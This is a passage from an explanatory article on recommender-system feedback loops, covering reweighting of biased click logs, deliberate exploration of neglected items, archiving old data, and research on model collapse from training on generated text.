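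Suppose half of a site's 2,000 visitors are fans of A's genre and click on A 90% of the time, while the rest click on it 30% of the time, so A's true overall click rate is 60%. Because of an early error, the system shows A to 10% of the fans and 90% of the others.

| Visitors | Chance of seeing A | Showings | Clicks | Weight per record | Weighted showings | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
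| 1,000 fans | 10% | 100 | 90 | 10 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 1,000 others | 90% | 900 | 270 | 1.11 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 360 | | 2,000 | 1,200 |

The plain average is 360 clicks in 1,000 showings, or 36%, so A looks worse than B, which has 50%. The weighted average is 1,200 out of 2,000, which is the correct 60%.

If the system never shows A to fans, their records would need a weight of 1/0, but there are no records to weight. The log shows only how other visitors respond to A, and they click 30% of the time. A's overall rate could be anything from 15%, if no fan would click, to 65%, if every fan would, and no calculation on this log can narrow the range.

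A very small chance is nearly as bad. If each fan has a 0.1% chance of seeing A, the log will contain about one showing to a fan, with a weight of 1,000. A's estimate will be 65% if that fan clicks and 15% if not. If the record is false, reweighting multiplies the error by 1,000, so engineers need to remove false records before reweighting.

Krauth and colleagues developed a version of reweighting for systems that never show a user the same item twice. Ordinary reweighting fails in these systems because an item's chance of being shown falls to zero once the user has seen it. Their method instead uses the user's reaction to the item from an earlier step. It assumes that the system had some chance of showing every item to every user at some point, and that users' reactions don't change over time.

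The researchers tested the method on 3,000 simulated users and 1,000 items. The average squared error of the predictions fell from 2.001 without any correction to 1.818, about 9% less, while the best earlier method reached 1.896. The simulation suited the new method because unseen items had a real chance of being shown. After the first step, the 100 items that ranked highest for a user were only ten times as likely to appear as the rest, so a low-ranked item started with about a 1 in 1,900 chance at each step, whereas a greedy recommender would have given it no chance. In the researchers' other simulations, a model trained on randomly chosen items still did better in most cases. None of the simulations included planted false records.

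### Showing neglected items on purpose

If the log contains no information about an item, the operator has to collect some. This data collection is a one-off version of the exploration that Su and colleagues tested with reserved slots. Once the false records are gone, forcing the system to show A 100 times has about a 97% chance of giving A an average above B's 50%.

The operator usually doesn't know which items are worth retesting. Retesting 10,000 neglected items 100 times each takes a million showings. If those items get clicks 30% of the time on average, against 50% for the items they displace, the platform loses about 200,000 clicks. A platform with a billion showings a day could run the test with less than a minute and a half of its traffic. The shop with a thousand recommendations a day would need almost three years, so it would have to choose which items to test, perhaps starting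 with those whose results dropped suddenly.

New showings can't bring back creators who have left, or quickly reverse a change in users' tastes.

### The dispute over model collapse

Research on generative models also bears on which data to keep. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on text written by an earlier model, then trained the next one on that model's text, and so on. Rare content disappeared first. They concluded that careless use of generated text causes "irreversible defects".

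The mechanism resembles the urn that loses its oldest ball after each draw. If a rare phrase happens not to appear in one generation's text, the next model has nothing to learn it from. But when the researchers kept 10% of the original text in every round of one experiment, performance fell only slightly.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) argued that the damage came from throwing the original data away. In a simple linear model, if each generation's data replace the previous data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations n. If new data are added to the old, the error is at most

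1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times its starting value. After ten generations, that is 1.55 times instead of ten times, and it never exceeds about 1.64. Experiments with language models and other generative models also avoided collapse when the data accumulated.

This doesn't settle the dispute, partly because researchers mean different things by "collapse". *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that even one generated example in a thousand can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, which is a much milder failure than losing the ability to write sensible text. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) kept all the data but trained each new model on a fixed-size sample, as a company with a limited budget might, and performance slowly got worse.

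Recommenders get new data from people, unlike language models trained on model-written text. A click on an item adds information about that item, whereas model-written text adds no new facts about how people write. Both systems can still lose the only evidence about something rare, and both can recover it if someone kept the original data.

If a fault lasts five weeks, a recommender that trains on the last month of data will have no record of A from before the fault. Archiving older logs lets the operator restore A's 60 clicks in 100 showings without training on those logs every day. The archive should also include each item's chance of being shown, which engineers need for reweighting and can't reliably reconstruct later. Old records are most useful for items whose appeal changes slowly. Last year's click rate may still be a good guide for a song, but a news site would learn little from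 last year's clicks on a story.
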